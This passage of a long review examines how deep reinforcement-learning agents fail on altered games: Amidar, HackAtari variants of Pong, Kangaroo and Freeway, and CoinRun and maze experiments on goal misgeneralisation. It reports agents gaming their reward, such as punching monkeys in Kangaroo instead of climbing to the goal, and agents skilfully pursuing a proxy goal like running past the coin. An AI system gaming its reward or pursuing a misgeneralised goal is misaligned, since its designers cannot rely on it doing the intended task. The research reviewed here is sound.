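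Double Q-learning did not prevent the problem. It uses the current network to pick the best next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value, so an overestimate by one network is less likely to enter the training target. But it corrects targets only for states in the agent's memory, and neither network has trained on the edited board.

Witty and colleagues also measured how far the test states lay from the training states in the network's last layer, where similar numbers mean that the network treats two states alike. States from the games with filled lines or a moved player, where the agent did worst, lay far from any training state. The network was therefore producing estimates where it had no data to constrain them, rather than simply treating the edited board as the usual one, which would have put the two close together.

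The consistent overestimation is not very surprising, because rewards in this version of Amidar are never negative. An agent that stands still until it dies has a true value of zero, so any positive estimate is too high. Witty and colleagues also found that value error was largest where total reward was lowest, and concluded that choosing good actions is related to judging values correctly. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because the error is the estimate minus the actual return, so it grows if play gets worse while the estimate stays the same. They also divided each average error by the reward collected under the same condition, which magnifies errors where reward is low.

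Some agents expect too little reward. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN in one agent, found that the agent's value estimates were too low. The design limited them to between −10 and 10, and the actual returns were often higher. That comparison used unedited games, but *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested simulated robots in unfamiliar states. It took states from one agent's successful runs and had another agent continue from there, much like the agent swaps in Amidar. For a humanoid robot controlled by soft actor-critic, a method that rewards some randomness in the agent's actions, the average value estimate was 590 in the agent's own states. In states from other agents trained the same way, it was 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it went on to fail. Those low estimates could have served as a warning,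 whereas the Amidar agent went on expecting rewards that it did not get.

### Random starts and other attempted cures

Witty and colleagues tried three remedies familiar from other kinds of machine learning, namely more training, a smaller network and more varied experience.

The agent's reward in normal play levelled off after about 50 million training actions. Copies saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions earned less in normal play but generalised slightly better.

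Shrinking the network helped in some cases, most of all when the researchers halved the fully connected layers, which combine visual features into value estimates. Removing the last of the three convolutional layers, which pick out those features, also helped, especially when the researchers had changed the enemies. A smaller network may have less room to store a separate response for each familiar screen, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

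Starting each training episode with random actions worked best. Witty and colleagues trained one agent with 30 of these actions and another with 50. The agent with 50 beat the baseline in every condition, and collected nearly twice the baseline's reward from human starts and in all five kinds of edited game. When an enemy was moved along its path, the agent did nearly as well as one trained only on that edit. If each action lasts four frames, as is usual for DQN, 50 actions take little more than three seconds of play. That is enough time for the player to meet the enemies at different points and fill the lines in a different order.

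Starting from varied states also gives the agent a correction it otherwise lacks, because after the random opening it plays as it normally would, and the rewards it collects show what those states are worth under its own policy. Weltevrede and colleagues later built a training method, Explore-Go, on the same idea. It begins each training episode with a period of deliberate exploration, then lets the agent pursue its goal from wherever it has ended up. In the game where adding random moves to a DQN agent's memory had helped only slightly, Explore-Go gave a much larger improvement and more accurate value estimates. It also worked with PPO and several other algorithms, though mostly on tasks where the agent has to reach a particular place.

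Restarting from old states had a similar effect on the robots. Lan and colleagues sometimes began a training episode from a state the agent had visited earlier in training, when it still moved differently. In most settings, this cut the failure rate of soft actor-critic agents in states reached by other agents to less than a third, without harming their normal performance.

These results make a good case for varied starts, but doubling the score of an agent that had fallen to a tenth of its normal reward would bring it back only to a fifth. Random starts may also not have improved how the Amidar network processes images. To check this, Witty and colleagues froze each network's convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps on a version of the game in which the enemies moved by a different rule. The agents trained with random starts did not consistently do better, even though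 they had coped better with the edits. Random starts may have done little more than make the agents familiar with a wider range of states.

### Agents trained on the edited games

Low reward after an edit could mean the edited game is harder. To check, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of the five edits and compared its average reward with the baseline agent's in the normal game.

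| Edit | Reward of an agent trained on that edit, as a share of the baseline's normal reward |
|---|---|
| Line added | 94% |
| Player moved | 90% |
| Lines filled in | 77% |
| Enemy shifted | 74% |
| Enemies removed | 14% |

The results for a moved player and filled lines matter most, because those edits left the baseline agent standing still. An agent of the same general type can learn to play both versions well, so neither is too hard for that type of agent.

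The 14 per cent is puzzling, since removing enemies ought to make the game easier. The remaining enemies move on the same schedule, so the baseline agent's usual moves would be at least as safe as before and would earn at least as much, unless the missing enemies were a source of points. Difficulty therefore can't easily explain the low figure. Training may have failed for some other reason, or the figure may be an error; Witty and colleagues do not explain it. Whatever the cause, the figure is a poor standard for comparison, because an agent that earned 20 per cent of the normal reward with enemies removed would appear to beat one trained on that version while still playing very badly. The baseline's reward in the normal game is a safer comparison for that edit.

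A similar argument suggests that an agent could earn more than 77 per cent with lines filled in, because replaying the baseline's usual moves would lose the points for at most four segments.

### One game and one kind of agent

Witty and colleagues studied one game and variants of one algorithm. They appear to have trained a single agent for most settings, so small differences, such as the effect of longer training, could be due to chance. However, scores that other researchers had already published for the original Amidar support their central finding.

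Researchers usually test Atari agents after up to 30 steps of doing nothing, which varies the start only a little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) raised the concern that agents might pass such a test by remembering sequences of actions. It therefore also started agents from 100 points in a human expert's play. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports both kinds of score for several versions of DQN, including one with the same three improvements as the agent of Witty and colleagues. These are the results for Amidar:

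| Player | After up to 30 idle steps | From human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,719.5 | 1,540.4 |
| DQN | 978.0 | 178.4 |
| DQN with double Q-learning | 1,793.3 | 169.1 |
| DQN with all three improvements | 2,296.8 | 238.4 |

The human score fell by about 10 per cent and the three agents' scores by 82 to 91 per cent. Some loss is expected for both the human and the agents, because points scored before the handover don't count. The best agent went from outscoring the human to scoring less than a sixth as much. Human starts are states that can be reached in the unaltered game, so the drop can't be due to a fault in Intervenidar or unrealistic edits.

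The same source also suggests that Amidar is an unusually severe case. The agent with all three improvements scored 366.0 in Breakout after idle steps and 354.6 from human starts, and its score in Demon Attack rose slightly. Across 57 games, its median score fell from 172 to 115 per cent of the human level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* concluded from its results over many games that its agents generalised appropriately, but a reader who looked only at such averages would not have noticed the failure in Amidar. The agent with all three improvements also lost about 70 per cent of its score in Ms. Pac-Man, another maze game. Perhaps an agent that knows only one route through a maze does badly from an unfamiliar start, whereas in Breakout the ball keeps returning the agent to situations it has met before.

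Other algorithms also fail more often outside their usual states, at least on some tasks. In the robot experiments of Lan and colleagues, PPO agents controlling the humanoid failed from 3.9 per cent of their own states and from 81.6 per cent of the states that other PPO agents had reached. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell when it took over a robot in a different one. With a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, PPO agents failed from only about 4 per cent of the states that other agents had reached. Neither task involves learning from pixels, so we can't tell from these results whether a PPO agent would also stand still in Amidar. Later researchers have tested several algorithms on edited versions of many Atari games.

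## Atari games made easier: agents that fail when the enemy stops moving

Researchers could only guess which details of the screen the agent relied on in Amidar, but they identified one in Pong. Pong is a simple version of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle, usually called the enemy, follows the ball, so an agent can get the ball's height from the enemy's position instead of from the ball itself.

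### Watching the enemy instead of the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the enemy's height matches the ball's. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the enemy may be easier to follow. The enemy's position is a shortcut because it predicts the right move only as long as the enemy keeps following the ball.

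The researchers noticed this because they had built an agent whose decisions a person can read. It starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and uses these numbers, rather than raw pixels, to pick an action. Once the agent was trained, the researchers converted the part that picks the action into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical position of the agent's paddle with that of the enemy's and made little use of the ball.

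To check whether ordinary agents did the same, the researchers made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing. Agents trained on normal Pong, including ones that learned from pixels, dropped to about the level of random play. They often failed even to hit the ball, which was still visible.

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, show which parts of the screen affect an agent's decision, but they had not revealed this problem. For the pixel-based agents, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would hope for a good player. However, a map shows only that an object matters, not what the agent uses it for. An agent could use the ball to judge when to move and the enemy to judge where, and its map would look much the same as if it used the ball for both.

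The researchers fixed the readable agent by deleting the enemy from its list of objects and training it again. The new agent could play both with and without a visible enemy. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not depend on the enemy. Both fixes require someone to know which cue is misleading.

Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had already reported a very similar problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley wrote their own version of Pong for an exhibit where visitors could play against an agent. The agent trained against an opponent that always followed the ball, and after about 6,000 rounds of training it frequently won. But it did no better than random play against a person, or against an opponent that moved at random while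 the ball was travelling away from that opponent. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agent was using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was.

They then made the ball larger, and the resulting agent outperformed all their other agents and could compete with a human. This result fits the idea that agents rely on the enemy's paddle because the ball is hard to see, but it comes from a single small experiment.

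Pong agents can also depend on their opponent's weaknesses. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) found that a standard DQN agent perfects a shot towards the top or bottom of the screen that the built-in opponent can't return. Beating this one opponent may not require much general skill at Pong.

### Changing a game through its memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers can't rewrite the rules directly, but they can change the numbers that a running game keeps in memory. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used this method to produce 50 variations of 16 games, and the collection later grew to more than 224 variations of 33 games.

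In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to zero turns every car black. In Pong, two cells hold the height of the enemy's paddle. Changing one has no effect because the game recalculates it at every step, so HackAtari freezes the enemy by changing the other. At each step, it compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine which way the ball is moving. While the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the enemy to the height at which it last hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the enemy can move again.

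Freezing the enemy is a slightly different test from hiding it, because the paddle stays visible but its position no longer indicates where the ball is. A person should be able to return the ball just as well as before.

### Why use an easier game?

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling showed in 2018 that DQN agents do badly on harder versions of the games they trained on. These failures are difficult to interpret because a human player would probably score lower on a harder game too. If an agent fails when the game becomes easier, difficulty is not an obvious explanation.

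In one of the simplest examples, the cars in Freeway stand still. The chicken can move only up and down, so the player can cross safely by moving up. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to the top floor to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. The easier version has no monkeys or coconuts.

But a game that is easier for people may not be easier for a learning agent. The HackAtari experiments checked this, much as Witty and colleagues did for Amidar, by training some PPO agents on the normal game and others on the altered one, for ten million frames each. The table gives the agents' average scores.

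| Altered game | Trained and tested on the normal game | Trained on the normal game, tested on the altered one | Trained and tested on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, enemy frozen | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
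| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, agents trained with the frozen enemy did slightly better than agents on the normal game. The altered game is therefore not too hard for a PPO agent, which can detect the ball well enough to play without the shortcut.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, agents scored nothing even after training on the easier version. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and in the normal game it sometimes hits a monkey and earns points. Removing the monkeys makes the game easier to play but much harder to learn by trial and error, because the agent must climb several floors before it receives much reward, and random moves rarely take it that far.

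Delfosse and colleagues found that agents playing the normal version of Kangaroo tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more reward than climbing to the joey. This specification gaming leaves the agent without a source of points when the monkeys disappear, because it never learned to climb. Its low score therefore doesn't show that it misunderstood anything about monkeys.

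The same researchers gave their readable agent an extra reward for moving along each floor towards the next ladder and for climbing. It lost the same amount for moving back, so it could not collect the reward by moving back and forth. The agent then completed the level and averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 without the extra reward. At least for this type of agent, a strategy that scored higher than punching monkeys was therefore available. Punching monkeys was a local optimum, like repeating the first level in Road Runner.

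Extra rewards can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the two flags of the next gate, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving down the slope again.

### Six algorithms and 17 games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They took agents trained on 200 million frames of a normal game, about 39 days of continuous play, and tested them on 32 variations of 17 games without further training. The agents used six algorithms: PPO, DQN, three later relatives of DQN (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, as in the test that the Brute failed.

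The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Every participant practised the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

The table shows typical scores on the normal game and then on the altered one. The agents' scores are averages of the middle half of the results, so a few exceptional games don't distort them. For the participants, the researchers calculated this average for each person and then took the mean.

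| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, enemy frozen | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, cars parked | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
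| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Bank Heist, two banks replaced by police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. On the normal versions, DQN outscored the participants in every game except Bowling. On the altered versions, the participants outscored DQN in 13 games, though only narrowly in Boxing, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

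Some variations did not lower the agents' scores. When Blüml and colleagues replaced the hero of Asterix with Obelix, C51's score rose from 7,766 to 81,812 and IMPALA's from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also scored about nine times as much in this version, so part of the rise came from more generous scoring. In Breakout, making all the bricks red did not hurt DQN's or PPO's scores, but making the paddle and ball red reduced both agents to about four points.

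In Freeway, M-DQN scored 34 on the normal game and almost nothing with parked cars, while IMPALA scored 35 with parked cars. A second variation, labelled as stopping the cars at the edge, reversed the order, with M-DQN scoring 40 and IMPALA only 11. Stationary cars alone are therefore not enough to make M-DQN fail, and their position seems to matter. IMPALA's success with the parked cars may be partly luck, since it scored much lower with another arrangement of stationary cars.

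Blüml and colleagues report scores but not what the chicken did. An agent that had learned to wait for a car to pass might wait forever beside one that never moves, which would explain a score of zero, but no one has confirmed this.

### How IMPALA could lose so much and stay above human level

Scores in different games have different scales, so Blüml and colleagues calculated each player's relative change after subtracting what random play would score:

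$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the player's score, $R$ is the score of random play, and the labels "old" and "new" refer to the normal and altered games. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so DQN beat it by 39.6 points in the normal game and by 5.6 with the enemy frozen, a loss of 86 per cent. The participants' margin over random play rose from 5.4 points to 8.4, a gain of 55 per cent.

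These percentages measure how well each player adapted, not how well each one played. Even after its 86 per cent drop, DQN was still slightly better at the altered game than the participants had been at normal Pong. Because the participants had started badly, their scores had little room to fall and plenty of room to rise.

IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents. It lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, but its average over all the variations stayed above human level because its original scores in some games were far above that level. In Breakout, its score fell by three quarters to 76, which is still more than twice the expert human standard of 30.5 that Blüml and colleagues used. That standard came from professional game testers in an earlier study and is much higher than the online participants' scores.

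It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues suggest in one place that the cause was its network design, and in another that it was its learning algorithm and the way it collects experience. They write in the main text that IMPALA was the only agent without the standard DQN network, but in the appendix that PPO also used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the result, because PPO did far worse.

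### Was the comparison with people fair?

The paper's main text gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, without explaining the difference. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and the researchers kept 128, after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Either figure means eight or nine people per game, which is a small group given how much scores varied. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the normal and altered versions don't overlap in only six games: Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest. Because the same people played both versions, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement in the other games.

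A more serious problem is that everyone played the altered version last. By then they had played the game for about half an hour, and beginners often improve quickly in that time. The study had no control group that kept playing the normal version, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Practice didn't help in every game, since most Ms. Pac-Man players were already doing slightly worse by the first test, perhaps because they were tired.

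People also had two advantages over the agents. Unlike the agents, they could keep learning during the 15 minutes on the altered game. At least some of them also knew what had changed, because players can read on the sample instruction page for Freeway that all cars have stopped, whereas an agent has to discover this from the screen.

These weaknesses matter for any claim about how much better people adapt, but less for the claim that the altered games are playable. Beginners doubled their score in Freeway when the cars were parked, so the agents probably didn't fail because crossing had become difficult.

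Not every variation was clearly a simplification. In Bank Heist, police cars replace two of the banks and chase the player, although each robbery is worth more. Every pixel-based agent tested on it scored zero, but the human score also fell slightly. The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is different rather than easier, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may also have learned a safe route that did not carry over. Seaquest without enemies resembles Kangaroo without monkeys. Agents had learned to score by shooting enemies, which this version removes. People still averaged about 12,200 points by scoring in another way, but the agents would have had to find a new source of reward without any training.

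### What a failure in an easier game can show

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is strong for Pong, where the cue is known, the correlation is almost perfect, the decision tree shows one agent using the cue, and removing the cue from that agent's input fixes the problem. For most of the other games, the only evidence is a lower score.

An agent can score lower in an altered game without having relied on any one cue. Changing a game's memory can produce unreachable states, which never occur in the original game, and a network may respond to them badly. The edited boards in Amidar are one example, and cars that stop moving are another. The agents base each decision on the last four frames, so cars that stay still through all four are new to them even if each frame looks ordinary. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels hardly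 changes how the game should be played, and many people wouldn't notice it, but DQN still lost almost nine tenths of its score. Its network may have been sensitive to small differences in the picture.

Even in Pong, the kind of failure is uncertain. Delfosse and colleagues compare it with CoinRun, where agents run to the end of a level instead of to the coin, and describe both as goal misgeneralisation. That would be right if the agent skilfully lined up its paddle with the frozen enemy while the ball went past, but if the paddle moved aimlessly, it would be a capability failure caused by a shortcut. A record of the paddle's movements would help settle this, but the published results are mainly scores.

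### Agents that receive a list of objects

If irrelevant details of the picture cause some of these failures, an agent that receives only the objects should do better. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. Some received a picture with the background removed, and others received a list of objects and their positions. One of them was the readable agent with the decision tree.

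Changes of colour hardly affected these agents. In Boxing, an agent that saw every object as a plain shape scored 96 both before and after the player's character was made red, while the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1. This is partly because the software that identifies the objects reads their positions from the game's memory, so the agent never has to recognise a red boxer in a picture. An agent that had to find the objects for itself could still fail when colours change.

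Delfosse and colleagues examined part of this problem by hiding 5 per cent of the objects at random and shifting the reported positions by a few pixels. The agents still learned to play about as well in eight of nine games, with Kangaroo the exception. However, they trained with these errors, so the test shows that they can learn from imperfect information but not whether they can cope with unfamiliar errors.

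Object-based agents did worse when Blüml and colleagues changed how a game worked. The agent that saw plain shapes scored 8,425 in normal Kangaroo and 0 with the dangers removed. Knowing where everything is doesn't help an agent that has never learned to climb to the joey. The readable agent did best, losing less than 30 per cent of its performance in 9 of the 15 games, but most rule changes still caused large losses for the group.

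Pong was an exception. Two agents that saw the objects without the background scored 18 and 19 on the normal game, and both scored 12 with the enemy frozen, while ordinary PPO scored −15. The two agents could still see the enemy's paddle, so they could have used the shortcut. Perhaps they relied on it less because the ball was easier to see without a background, as it was in Neuwirth and Riley's version with the larger ball. Nobody has tested this directly, and the object-based agents may also have differed in other ways, since some trained on 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

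### Is it always best to train on the test game?

The retrained PPO agents in HackAtari, like those in Amidar, served as a standard for what an agent could achieve on the altered game. Using them this way assumes that training on the test game gives the best result. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that it often does not. The title refers to a tennis player who learns the basic strokes better indoors, without wind, and then plays better outdoors too.

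They wrote small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and made them unpredictable by adding random noise to the rules. The rules of such a game amount to a list of probabilities, one for each state that could follow a given state and action. Bono and colleagues added a small random number to each probability and rescaled the results so that they summed to one:

$$T_\delta(s, a, s') = \frac{|S|\,T(s, a, s') + \delta_{s'}}{|S| + \sum_{s''} \delta_{s''}}$$

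Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the original probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and $|S|$ is the number of states. Each $\delta$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise ones. The noise makes some normally impossible moves possible, so a ghost might occasionally jump to a distant part of the maze.

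The researchers trained one group of agents on the noisy game and another on the original, then tested both on the noisy game. On one Pac-Man maze, the agents trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels, with two learning methods and two ways of exploring. The researchers averaged these results over 500 agents. Across 60 variations of the three games, they found several more cases, including some where they had changed how the ghosts or the computer's paddle behaved instead of adding noise.

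Exploration seems to explain much of the difference. Agents trained on the original game did as well as agents trained on the noisy game, or better, when both groups had tried much the same actions in the same states. They did worse when they had missed states and actions that the noisy game led the other group to explore.

This helps explain the scores of zero in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. An agent trained on the altered game may score badly because it rarely finds a reward there, so its score doesn't show how well an agent could play. An agent might do better if it first learned to climb in a version with some reward along the way, then moved to the danger-free game.

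The result is compatible with the failures in Pong. Most of Bono and colleagues' agents stored their values in a table and learned about each arrangement of the game separately, so they couldn't carry over a reliance on the enemy's position from one arrangement to another. A neural network has to generalise from the screens it has seen, and in normal Pong almost all of them show the enemy's paddle level with the ball.

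## CoinRun and coloured mazes: skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

The scores from altered Pong did not make clear whether the agents were still playing skilfully. Experiments with the platform game CoinRun provide clearer evidence because the researchers also recorded where the agent went. The agent crossed difficult levels skilfully but ran past the coin it had been rewarded for collecting during training.

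### How many levels does an agent need?

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, which determines the level's layout and difficulty. There are about four billion seeds, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

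In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, CoinRun's designers at OpenAI varied the number of training levels. They trained every agent with PPO for 256 million steps, using either the small network from DQN or a deeper one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
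|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. With the deeper network, the gap between success rates on training levels and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to less than one as the number of training levels grew to 16,000. These results came out in 2018, and earlier studies of transfer between levels had used far fewer. The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the squares around it, the gap was still 12 points after training on 16,000 levels.

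Making agents' actions more random during training also improved their results on new levels. The designers trained agents on 500 levels and either replaced some of their actions with random ones or rewarded them for varying their actions. Both changes helped more than standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Random starts had a similar benefit in Amidar.

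*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied the same approach to a suite of generated games called Procgen. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game did much worse on new levels in most games.

### Falling into lava

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested agents in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only obstacle. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and falling into lava as a catastrophe. They trained five PPO agents on each of four training sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Even agents that played their training levels perfectly could fall into lava on new ones, although lava had been present throughout training.

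The reward may have made this worse. An agent lost 5 points whether it fell into lava or ran out of time, so it had little reason to stay where it was when unsure of a jump.

In a simpler game on a five-by-five grid, the agent lost a point for entering lava and received no penalty for running out of time. DQN agents trained on 1,000 grids still entered the lava on new ones. Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes by giving less weight to any single network's overestimate of a fatal move. Adding a blocker, a separate network that predicts whether a move will lead into lava and blocks it if the risk is too high, also reduced them. The blocker was sometimes too cautious and prevented the agent from reaching the goal.

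Combining several agents did not help significantly in CoinRun. OATML, the Oxford research group that ran the experiments, suggests that the reason is the delay between action and consequence. The character can land in the lava about five steps after it jumps, and it can't change course in mid-air. When five agents vote, they can also switch from one agent's plan to another's halfway through a manoeuvre.

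The five agents' value estimates did provide a warning of catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues combined the estimates' average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ into $U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$ and used it to predict catastrophes so that an agent could call for human help. Including the spread improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels, but it helped less for agents trained on more levels and for predictions ten steps ahead. A warning one step before the character lands in lava would usually come too late, because the character would already be in the air.

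These agents failed because they lacked skill on new levels, and more training levels should help. But more levels from the same generator can't correct a pattern that all of them share, such as the coin at the far right of every generated CoinRun level. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) warned that agents can adapt too closely to the kind of levels a generator produces.

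### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This happened in all ten training runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

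Coin counts can hide this failure because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* in much the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that ignored the screen and switched at random between three rightward moves. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it survived longer. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues watched, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the character.

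Langosco and colleagues instead calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and found that their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have had a weak influence on the agents' behaviour.

In the original training levels, an agent that headed for the right-hand end earned the same reward as one that sought the coin, so reward alone did not favour either behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often, and changing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. The network and learning method could therefore learn to seek the coin, given some training levels where its position varied.

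Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. Their company's proprietary method, ACE, first let an agent explore 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. It then produced two guesses about what the reward was for, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person picked the right guess from example pictures, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. It collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels, or 65.42 per cent when it pursued both guesses without a person's choice. The company says this solves the CoinRun challenge, but the better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and outsiders can't readily check a proprietary method.

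### Cheese, gems and keys

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese at a random place in a region around the corner. Larger regions produced better results, but the agents still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

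A third experiment removed location as a cue. The agent trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward fits "find something yellow" and "find a line" equally well, so the agent learned the wrong goal only if its designers wanted it to find lines.

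Agents can also pursue a useful step as if it were the goal. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth collecting. They then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had collected.

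Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys is easier to learn because chances to collect them come up more often than the reward. In training, collecting more keys nearly always led to more open chests.

### Is "goal" the right word?

A network that makes the character run right and jump over obstacles may have no representation of a destination, so saying it has a goal could suggest planning that isn't there. Langosco and colleagues partly accept this objection. They use the word "goal" for behaviour that looks goal-directed, acknowledge that other goals might explain what they saw, and say that their experiments do not show a network searching internally for ways to meet an objective.

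To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or just heading right, researchers changed the wall so that the character could pass through it. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The agent's value estimate followed a different cue. It was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, and across 950 pictures the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it. The policy therefore took the character away from the place with the highest estimated value. This is possible because PPO uses value estimates to adjust the policy during training, not to choose actions during a test. The mismatch also counts against the idea that a single goal guided everything the agent did.

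The maze agent's behaviour is harder to explain as a directional habit. The mazes have only one route between any two squares, so the path to the upper right corner may start down or to the left. A mouse that moved up or right whenever possible would often get stuck in a dead end. To reach the corner reliably, the agent has to choose different turns in different mazes.

To separate goals from capability without looking inside the network, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

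$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

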